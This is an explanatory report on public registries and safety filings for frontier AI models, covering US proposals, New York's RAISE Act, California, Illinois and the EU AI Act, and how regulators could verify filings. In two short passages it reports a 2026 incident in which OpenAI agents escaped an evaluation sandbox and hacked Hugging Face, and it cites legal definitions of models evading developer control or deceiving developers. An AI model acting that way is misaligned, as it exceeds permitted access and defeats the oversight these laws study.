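# Public registries of frontier AI models, safety filings and compute, and how a regulator could verify them

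## What a registry of AI models is, and who has proposed one

A registry of AI models is an official list of the most capable AI models, or of the companies that build them. A government agency keeps the list, and the companies write the entries, either because the law requires it or because being listed brings them some legal benefit. Governments already keep registries of cars, pesticides, medical devices, corporations and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Extending the practice to AI is harder than its advocates suggest, because outsiders mostly cannot inspect the software being registered, and the companies describing it are competitors with good commercial reasons to reveal little.

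A filing is the document that a company gives the regulator, whether or not anybody publishes it. A registry entry may be a single line giving a model's name, its maker and a date, while the filing behind it runs to many pages that only officials read. Most schemes also need a rule for deciding which models belong on the list. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is a count of all these operations, not the number performed per second.

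A frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its time, so the set changes every few months. The term is loose without a number, and legislators have used numbers instead. New York and California set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes that a model qualifies above 10^25. In late July 2026 the White House was reportedly close to finishing a voluntary review scheme for frontier models, but the definition of one was still an open question, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026).

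### What to list, and what for

Developers are the easiest to list, because a company's legal name and address don't change when it retrains a model. An entry for a model carries more information but goes out of date faster. A registry could also list training runs, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model. This would give the government the earliest warning, but at that point the developer can report only plans and estimates. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since repealed, called for reports on "ongoing or planned" training, as *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes.

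A registry can serve several purposes. One is to identify who is responsible. When a corporation registers, for example, it names an agent to accept legal papers, so that anybody with a claim against it knows where to send them. Another is to inform the public. Patients can search the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drug database to confirm that a medicine has approval. A registry can also trigger duties, if the law attaches testing, reporting or security rules to whatever is on it.

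These purposes are less compatible than advocates tend to suggest. A correct name and address is almost enough to establish responsibility, but informing the public requires publishing information that companies would rather keep private. Once a registry entry triggers duties, a company gains by reporting a figure just below the threshold, and that is when the regulator most needs a way to verify the figure.

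### Four levels of checking

The lowest level is a deposit, in which the agency accepts an entry as filed. In a completeness check, staff check whether the company has filled in every required field with something plausible, without testing whether it is true. A substantive check examines the evidence behind all entries or a sample of them, as when a tax office asks some taxpayers for their receipts. The highest level is an independent test, in which the regulator or an outside body tests the listed item itself.

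The length of a registry's form is a poor guide to how demanding the registry is, because one with a short form may send inspectors while one with a long form may verify nothing. McKernon and colleagues describe a demanding one, the US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers organisations that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins. Inspectors confirm what those organisations have disclosed, and officials run background checks on key staff.

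### The proposals of 2023, 2024 and 2026

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly complained in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (July 2023) that governments knew only what companies chose to disclose about generative AI. Gillian Hadfield is a scholar of law and technology who had advised OpenAI since 2018, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher. They wanted each country to register models above a threshold of size and capability, set "near and slightly above" GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the model itself and the data files.

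The scheme relied on a ban on deploying an unregistered model or using its services, which would bind customers as well as developers. A developer that made inadequate or deceptive disclosures would at least lose its registration. Hadfield and colleagues expected that most companies that complied would mean no harm anyway, and that much of the benefit would come from exposing those that didn't register. That is a fair point, but it does less to address a company that registers on time and gives misleading information.

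McKernon and colleagues, Hadfield among them, turned the commentary into a working design. Under their example thresholds a model would qualify if it met any one of these conditions:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data, a token being the small unit (a word or part of one) in which developers count text;
- at least 10^12 active parameters, meaning the adjustable values inside the model that are in use at any one time;
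- at least 10^23 FLOP, for models that developers trained mainly on data from certain dangerous fields or that have shown they can ease entry to them. The fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons and toxicity, biological sequences and weapons, cyberattack, and autonomous replication or self-improvement.

They chose the numbers to leave out every model deployed before January 2024 and to catch the generation after it.

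The form they drew up asks for the developer's legal identity and contacts, which parts of the model are open to the public, total and active parameters, training compute including later fine-tuning, a high-level description of the architecture, general information on hardware, the security measures around the model, its purpose in plain language, and how the company monitors it after release. Developers would also report the methods and results of any evaluations they had run, but would not be required to run them. On training data, the form asks for the amount and the broad type (text, images, genetic sequences and so on). It leaves out sources and copyright status for now, out of concern that demanding them would turn the laboratories against the registry and delay it.

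Developers would register a model before deploying it publicly. McKernon and colleagues considered requiring registration earlier, much as drug makers must register a new drug before clinical trials begin. They conceded that a model can do harm inside the laboratory, through theft or loss of control during testing, but settled on deployment because early figures are unreliable and laboratories build many models they never release. Developers would then confirm or update each entry twice a year.

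They also decided against attaching licensing or mandatory standards to the registry. They argued that a licence decides who may do something at all, which works in mature industries where the authorities know which precautions help. AI evaluation had not reached that stage, so they thought the registry should collect information that companies mostly have already and leave standards to later laws.

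Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, restates the case in more theoretical terms. Her argument centers on "legibility", a term she takes from the political scientist James Scott. The idea is that a state can tax, police or protect only what it can see, which is why states invented land maps and official surnames. Frontier models are illegible in this sense because companies treat how they build them as trade secrets, and researchers cannot buy one and take it apart as they could a car. The disclosures she wants resemble the earlier lists but add the sources of the training data, which the 2024 design had left out.

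Only the government would see any of it. Hadfield compares this to tax, where officials see commercial details but nobody concludes that the public should too. She leaves public transparency to separate laws, which could run alongside the registry. The 2024 design is nearly as closed. Its only public element is a search page where anyone can check whether a given model has an entry.

That page is for buyers. In all three proposals, customers help enforce registration, much as employers help enforce the law when they must check that a new hire may work in the country. Hadfield adds that if buyers must keep verifying registration, perhaps each time their software calls the model, then suspending a registration would stop sales of the model almost at once, which she calls an "off-switch".

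None of the three proposals involves much checking. The 2023 proposal amounts to a filing requirement with penalties. Hadfield's paper adds penalties for incomplete filings as well as fraudulent ones, which implies at least a completeness check. The 2024 design goes furthest, requiring parameter counts and compute to be accurate to within 10 per cent and token counts to within 5 per cent. Reported compute would be compared with "an independent assessment of the value". That would be a substantive check if somebody made the assessment, but the recommendation names nobody to do it. McKernon and colleagues also admit that officials would struggle to verify a description of a model's architecture, and that developers might keep their descriptions vague as a result.

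The strongest enforcement device in the proposals, requiring buyers to check that a model is registered, gets models onto the list but does not ensure that the filings are accurate. A phone maker meets this requirement by finding the model listed, even if the compute figure in the confidential filing is wrong by a factor of ten. Fines help only if someone can detect a false filing. McKernon and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which paid billions for software that cheated emissions tests. But engineers caught Volkswagen by measuring exhaust from cars on the road, and Hadfield says outsiders lack that kind of access to frontier models.

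*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a much stricter scheme, modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. A developer would need authorisation before training a large model. It would then agree with the regulator on a set of experiments, and could deploy the model only after the regulator had verified the results. The proposal lists the lack of reliable experiments as one obstacle, and McKernon and colleagues give much the same reason for not requiring any experiments.

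### Companies or models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that laws of this kind start from the wrong unit. Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper, and Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale. The paper is about AI regulation in general, not registries, but their argument bears directly on what a registry should list.

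A law that demands a filing for each new model has two problems. The first is that it must define "new", which is hard because developers fine-tune models, combine them and wrap them in other software. A broad definition would cover every minor tweak, while a narrow one could miss an important change. The second is that some dangers come from how a company operates or combines models, not from any single model. A company may guard a valuable algorithm badly, fail to vet its staff or quietly abolish an internal safeguard. It may also combine a very capable agent that knows no dangerous biology with a weaker model that does. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers. A drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory because of what its maker does next, but a failure in a bank's own processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

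Their sample statute would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered companies might report at fixed intervals on new capabilities and the tests they had run. They might also report any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whatever the company called it.

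Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two objections to their own spending test. The first is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries. They reply that courts and regulators have long experience of seeing through such arrangements, and that the split would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. The more serious objection is that the test would miss a small company with a dangerous model. They admit that they have no very good answer for how to regulate serious risks from behind the frontier.

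Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is persuasive on the question of who is responsible, because it is the company that can be sued, fined or inspected. But the registry proposals rely on buyers, who need a list of models to look up the product. Suspending one model is also a much less drastic step than suspending everything a company sells. The 2024 design answers part of the objection by grouping versions into families. A developer would file a full new entry when a version exceeds the best in its family by some margin, for example 20 per cent, in size, compute or data. Ball and Ramakrishnan also allow for hybrids, such as duties that apply to the whole company once it has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP.

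The spending test would also be difficult to verify, though probably less so, because research spending, unlike a FLOP count, appears in accounts that an auditor has usually seen. But the sample statute defines the covered research partly by its aim, so a large technology company would still have to decide which of its engineers to count.

### Thresholds that age

OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 exposed a weakness in thresholds based on training compute. The model works through a problem before answering, and its performance improved with the computation it spent while answering, which these thresholds ignore. The smaller o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations. They add that training compute is getting harder to define. For example, it is unclear whether a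 developer should count the compute that generated synthetic training data, or a run that failed and had to restart. A company near the threshold therefore has some room to choose what it counts.

Gains in efficiency also make a compute threshold less reliable over time. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given standard of performance halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could be matched two years later with a sixth to an eighth of that compute, and the equally capable new model would fall below the threshold for registration. Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, companies well behind the frontier start to cross a threshold meant for the leaders.

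The 2024 answer is to use several measures at once and keep revising them. Hadfield's reply is that her threshold marks where the government loses visibility, not where danger begins, and she expected it to move. This answers the complaint that nobody has shown 10^26 operations to be hazardous, but it is little help with o1-mini, which the government could see into no better than the larger model in the same family. The fair defence of a crude threshold is probably that mistakes do less harm in a registry than under licensing. A company registered unnecessarily only has to fill in a form. Missing models that fall below the threshold is the more serious mistake, and somebody in government has to notice them and move the threshold.

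### Too weak, or too strong

One objection is that if the registry sets no standards and requires no tests, a developer can file an honest description of a dangerous model and release it the same afternoon. Hadfield answers that the entries would give officials a view across all developers that no single company has, that the staff who read them would form the beginnings of a competent regulator, and that suspension is available for emergencies. Bullock (2026) makes a broader argument for similar patience. He and Christoph Winter defend "radical optionality", the view that governments should avoid over-regulating now while building the capacity to regulate far more powerful systems later.

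Capacity is also the idea's weakest point. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a brief on the article, warns that licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear criteria, which could take years to set up, and might favour rich companies over poorer ones. It adds that many of these concerns also apply to registration. Cuéllar, who co-wrote the 2023 registry proposal, also co-wrote the Guha article. Hadfield worked on all three registry papers, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly both worked on the 2024 one, so the three are better read as stages of one position than as independent support for a registry.

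Who would hold the registry is also unsettled. McKernon and colleagues want it inside government, and cite Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft as a warning against delegation. American debate has recently shifted toward delegation. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from July 2026, industry and the administration could soon agree on a body like FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers.

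The opposite fear is that registration will grow into licensing, and the proposals themselves supply much of the evidence for it. McKernon and colleagues insist that their registry is no "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but the same document lists licensing, mandatory off-switches and access restrictions among the things a registry could make possible. It also recommends making evaluations a condition of entry once good ones exist. The 2023 commentary calls registration a "foundational step" towards licensing where policymakers see a need for it.

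One reply is that each of those steps would take a new decision, and that officials who know what they are regulating may well choose lighter rules than frightened officials would. This has some weight, but the power to suspend registration makes it harder to sustain. McKernon and colleagues define a licensing scheme as one that takes effect before release and can remove a product from the market. Hadfield's registry takes effect before release, and suspension can remove a model from the market. In 2023 the stated ground for losing registration was a bad filing, but by 2026 it had become the discovery of a serious enough risk. The remaining difference from licensing is that a developer doesn't have to prove anything to register, which matters a good deal to a company waiting to launch but less to one whose model has been suspended.

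The executive order of June 2026 on voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators expressly ruled out any reading of it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to the Hoover Institution. Proposals to Congress and the administration have continued. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports a plan from the group Americans for Responsible Innovation under which companies would disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Anthropic, a leading developer, has been showing lawmakers a draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which draws on reporting by Politico. Under the draft, independent evaluators, rather than models, would register with the Commerce Department, and they would periodically examine the laboratories and their models. The department could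 ask a federal judge to suspend a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The power to stop a model therefore does not have to depend on a registry of models, which should reassure some opponents of a registry and give pause to supporters who want one mainly for that power.

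## New York's register of frontier developers, with the filings in California and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will create a register of companies rather than models, the kind that Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument favours. Section 1428 of the General Business Law, which is part of the Act, requires the largest developers to file a statement about themselves and the state to publish a list of those that have filed.

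The legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the rewritten Act on 27 March 2026. The rewritten Act uses the same thresholds as California's law, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

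### Who must file

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the costs. A company is a large frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The operations count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material changes.

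The Act applies to models developed, deployed or operating in New York, even if the developer is headquartered in California. It exempts Empire AI, a public-private computing partnership, and academic research at the state's accredited universities.

Under the compute test, a company counts as a frontier developer once it has begun a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, so it may have to register before the model exists. Under the revenue test, a laboratory with nothing yet on sale can stay off the register even if it has raised billions of dollars from investors.

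Each company applies both tests to itself. Its accountants can determine whether it meets the revenue test, but the Act does not require it to state its training compute in any document. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, advises developers to record their computing assumptions in a memorandum, but the Act does not require them to send it to the state. An official who suspects that an unregistered company has crossed 10^26 operations would have to start from outside estimates.

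### What the statement contains and what the public sees

The disclosure statement must contain:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
- its owners;
- the names and details of three contacts, the first of whom must handle inquiries from the state.

A privately held developer must name everyone who beneficially owns 5 per cent or more of it, or did so in the previous five years. A beneficial owner is whoever really holds the stake, even through another company. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer need only name holders of 50 per cent or more. A laboratory inside a large listed group will therefore usually have to name only its parent company.

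A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the frontier model passes to someone else. The last trigger is a little odd because the statement doesn't have to name any models, so an official reading it could not tell that one had a new owner.

This is the information in an ordinary company register, and it identifies who is responsible. The state must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed, without their contact details. The law expressly excludes only those details, so the state could perhaps publish addresses and owners too, but the list of developers is all it has to publish, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

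The list therefore need not include any models, training compute or test results. A hospital choosing between two AI models could learn from the list that both developers had filed, but not whether either model had passed a safety test or even existed. The Act also does not require customers to consult the list, so New York lacks the enforcement device that the proposals by Hadfield and McKernon relied on. A company missing from the list may fall below a threshold, have no connection with New York, or be breaking the law.

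The state could fill much of the gap in the register without a new statute. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office" that administers the Act, and section 1429 lets that office consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. On a natural reading, the office could require a list of models and a compute figure for each, though companies might contest such a rule.

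### Paying for the register, and failing to file

The companies on the register pay for it. The Department of Financial Services must divide all the costs of administering the Act among large frontier developers in "pro rata shares", though the section does not state what the shares are proportional to. If a company stays off the register, its competitors pay more, so they have some reason to point out its absence.

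The office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for not filing, after notice and a hearing. A full year without a filing would cost a company $365,000, or about 0.07 per cent of annual revenue for one at the $500 million revenue floor. The office can also collect the unpaid assessments, which may be larger. If ten companies split a $10 million budget equally, for example, each would owe $1 million a year.

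The same daily penalty applies to a company that files false information and fails to correct it. The section does not define when the count of days begins. If it begins only once officials point out the error, a company that then corrects it promptly would pay almost nothing. The penalty would mainly encourage companies to correct errors after officials find them, and would do little to deter false entries that nobody is likely to notice.

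The Attorney General's penalties are separate and much larger, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They apply when a large frontier developer:

- fails to publish or send a document that the Act requires;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own safety rules;
- fails to report a serious incident;
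- breaks those safety rules.

The Attorney General has to sue to recover the money, but the office can impose the daily penalty itself. If each missing safety document counts as a separate violation, a company that skipped four quarterly filings could owe up to $10 million in penalties, about 27 times the penalty for staying off the register for a year.

It is unclear whether the larger penalties could also apply to a failure to register. A disclosure statement is arguably a document the Act requires a company to send, and section 1428 adds its daily penalty "in addition to" any other in the Act. But the National Law Review treats the two penalties as distinct provisions. According to the payments news site The Paypers, a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work.

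Section 1428 resembles a licence because it bans operating a model without a filing, but it gives officials no power to stop a model or suspend a registration. It is much weaker than Hadfield's design, in which suspension was the main threat. A large company may still find it embarrassing to openly break a state law, which is probably a better reason to expect compliance than the fine.

### The safety filings that sit outside the register

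Most of what the public can learn under the Act will appear on the companies' own websites. Every frontier developer, including one below the revenue floor, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

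The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

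Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework that explains how they test for such risks, respond to the results, guard unreleased models and decide on deployment. They must follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess risks, but the Act does not require it to hire any. Since the Attorney General can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, specific promises carry more legal risk than vague ones, which gives companies a reason to draft vaguely.

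The Act's penalty section covers only large developers. A smaller company with a frontier model must publish transparency reports, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the section sets no fine for breaking these rules. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act either.

### Risks inside the laboratory

The most novel filing covers models that the public never uses. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that laboratories often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. His example is the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI agents gained internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a machine learning platform. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased internal research model. A registry of deployed models, such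 as the one McKernon and colleagues proposed, would not have listed that model.

Every three months, large developers must send New York a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, unless the office agrees to another schedule. Current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, according to the National Law Review, so the summary for the first full quarter under the Act will be due on 30 April 2027. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

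The duty covers summaries of assessments that the company makes using methods it chooses. The framework must explain how the company assesses internal use, so the company cannot ignore the subject. But the New York State Senate's text of the Act does not require the company to attach the underlying test results or expressly empower the office to demand them. An official could notice that a summary is late, thin or inconsistent with the previous one, but would struggle to tell whether it is accurate.

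A developer must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents.

The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (its parameters) or loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face that hurt nobody and fell short of the catastrophic thresholds would qualify only if the model had used deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls, in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could still be disputing whether an attack met that test when the 72-hour reporting period ended. The state may therefore first hear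 of some serious failures from the press.

### The office that will read the filings

Governor Hochul proposed the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) on 13 January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount*, 2026). It sits within the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. The office made its first full-time hire only on 21 September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The hire, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company, and he became deputy director for the Act.

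When Gilman started, department staff with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already at work, and the state expected more full-time staff within weeks or months, the radio station WRFA reported. The state had not announced the office's final size. Its budget set aside $10.4 million for computer systems and staff, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a second-hand Ukrainian report. If the figure is right, it would pay for a competent small office but not for a laboratory that could test every large developer's models.

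The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, according to *纽约推出 AI 监管新规，OpenAI、Anthropic 需 72 小时内上报安全事故*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have until 1 January 2027 to register. The duty to publish the list begins that day.

As written, the Act has the register collect disclosure statements but does not tell officials to verify them, although they must review the incident reports that developers send. A portal that rejects blank fields would add a simple completeness check. Officials could also compare ownership and addresses with corporate records fairly easily. The safety summaries are the most important part to check, but also the hardest.

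The state may also get expertise from the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which Hochul launched on the day the portal opened. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital funding. About 80 researchers will test AI systems for safety and security, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, and the centre will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks.

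The centre's testing could independently check some entries, but probably only for models already on the market. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, and that the RAISE Act won't open up unreleased models. Researchers can therefore examine publicly available models, but not the models whose risks the quarterly summaries describe. The Act gives the centre no right of access. Its findings may still embarrass a company whose published claims fail testing, and the Attorney General could use them as evidence of a misleading statement.

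Employees are another check, perhaps a better one for secret models. In September the Attorney General's office publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development, as Spangler describes. On 17 November it announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit. An engineer who has seen the original test results can recognise a false summary in a way that DIGIT cannot, but someone must be willing to risk their job to report it.

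### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to The Paypers, it requires frontier laboratories to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The confidential reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These requirements do not include a public register of developers, so a reader has to know a company's name and look on its website.

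New York and California otherwise "mandate identical frontier AI frameworks and transparency reports" and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company can therefore write one framework for both states, which saves money but means that the second filing adds little evidence about whether the first is accurate. California, like New York, collects the filings without verifying them, though its whistleblower protections give employees a safer way to challenge them.

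Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 with similar requirements and adds yearly independent audits from 2028. An auditor can compare a company's promises with its records, which neither New York's list nor California's publication rule provides for. If a framework promises a weapons evaluation before every major release, for example, the auditor can look for the evaluation, check its date and see who approved the release.

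Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an audit, which is a substantive check. But the audit assesses whether a developer complies with its own framework, so a developer that promises little will pass more easily than one that promises a lot. The auditor also need not repeat the developer's tests on the model, which would require different skills and much deeper access.

The reliability of an audit also depends on the auditor. California's AB 1405 addresses this with a register of AI auditors, rather than of developers or models. The register could help a company or a court see who claims to be qualified, and give the public somewhere to direct complaints. It does not itself verify safety filings. It becomes useful when another law, such as SB 315, creates a duty to hire an auditor, and even then its value depends on whether the state tests auditors' competence before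 listing them.

At the end of October 2026, New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0, under which state-licensed "frontier examiners" would evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, defended the idea in StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). He said examiners need the same technical background as the companies' own researchers, and pointed out that the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had limited access and only a few days.

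The bill would also replace the revenue floor with a spending test, covering companies that had spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years. This would include a well-funded laboratory with no product. Covered companies would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated, and would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk.

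DIGIT could then limit the compute a company uses for training and automated research, where necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General could ask a court to halt dangerous activities. The present filings give DIGIT no compute figures, so it couldn't easily tell whether a company had obeyed a limit. As of early November, the bill had only just been introduced, and DIGIT had none of the powers it proposed.

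### Sharing filings between states

Three states with overlapping rules will soon hold separate confidential files on the same few companies. Narayan proposes that New York share its safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulation, which could give states a secure channel without new legislation. The RAISE Act allows at least New York's side of this sharing. DIGIT may choose to send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and New York exempts whatever DIGIT sends from its public-records law.

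The most obvious benefit of sharing filings between states is speed, because New York receives incident reports within three days and California may wait fifteen. Sharing could also expose contradictions, such as a company describing an internal model as low-risk in one state and reporting a serious incident involving it in another. Officials who saw both filings would know to ask questions. Comparing filings takes little work, but it can only catch companies that are inconsistent, and a company that sent the same misleading summary to every state would seem more credible as a result.

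### Washington's attempts to override the states

All of these state laws face the threat of federal pre-emption, in which valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the first version of RAISE. The order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. It also announced an AI Litigation Task Force to bring such challenges. When Hochul presented her first hire in September 2026, a White House official told Spangler that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation.

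The complaint has some merit, because a developer operating in all three states faces two different incident deadlines and an audit rule that applies in only one of them. It is stronger against the incident rules than against the rules on published frameworks, which New York rewrote to match California's.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress has to displace the law by statute, or a court has to strike it down. New York opened its portal in November despite the order, and Snyder was still citing the lack of a federal AI policy as a reason for states to act. If a court struck down part of the RAISE Act, a severability clause would keep the rest in force. The register could therefore survive without the safety filings, but the public would then have little more than a list of companies.

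New York also allows a federal standard to replace its own, but only for incident reporting. DIGIT can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to New York's. A developer that follows the designated standard complies with the state's reporting rules, but must still send DIGIT a copy of each report.

The voluntary accord that six technology companies have signed with the Trump administration is probably no such replacement. The signatories agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, the day before RAISE takes effect, to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The commitments announced at their meeting with officials cover auditors, board committees and internal controls, but set no deadline for telling a government about an incident.

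## The EU's notifications and public list of systemic-risk models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the maker of a very capable model to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and requires the Commission to publish a list of such models. New York will list only companies. As written, the Act comes much closer to the registry that McKernon and colleagues designed than any American state law does. But the Commission does not appear to have published the list, although companies have had to send notifications since August 2025.

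### Which models qualify

A model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Its provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the market, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

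The Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", its term for possible large-scale harm, for example through help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over the model. Their providers must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

Under Article 51, a model counts as a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities, and it is presumed to have them once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. That is a tenth of the threshold in New York and California, so the EU rule should cover more models. The Commission is reviewing the EU threshold.

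The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists the criteria, which include the size or quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The European Commission says autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for models that power AI agents. The Commission could therefore designate a model like o1-mini, but only if officials learn enough about it to suspect that it poses systemic risk.

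The compute figure is cumulative and includes the computation spent on pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, according to one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles. That settles one of the uncertainties Ball and Ramakrishnan raised. The Commission's guidelines let a provider estimate the total from the hardware it used or from the size of the model and its training data. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant.

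Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the total is roughly 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. If the chips averaged 5 per cent less, the total would be about 9.85 × 10^24 and the presumption would not apply. The company makes this estimate itself, and few people outside it have the records to correct it.

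### Notice, rebuttal and designation

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. The notice can therefore be due while the model is still in training. It must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. A provider that decides its model is below the threshold sends no notice, so the Commission receives evidence mainly about models whose status nobody disputes.

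A provider can argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. It might claim that a large training run went badly and produced a model no better than much smaller ones. If the arguments are too weak, the Commission rejects them and the model keeps its systemic-risk status. Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision and does not require the provider to delay release while it waits.

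If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody has notified it about, it can designate the model as such on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The panel's 60 independent experts have held their first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons.

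### The missing list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and to keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. The article sets no date for the first edition and does not specify what an entry must contain, so a list of names alone would probably satisfy it.

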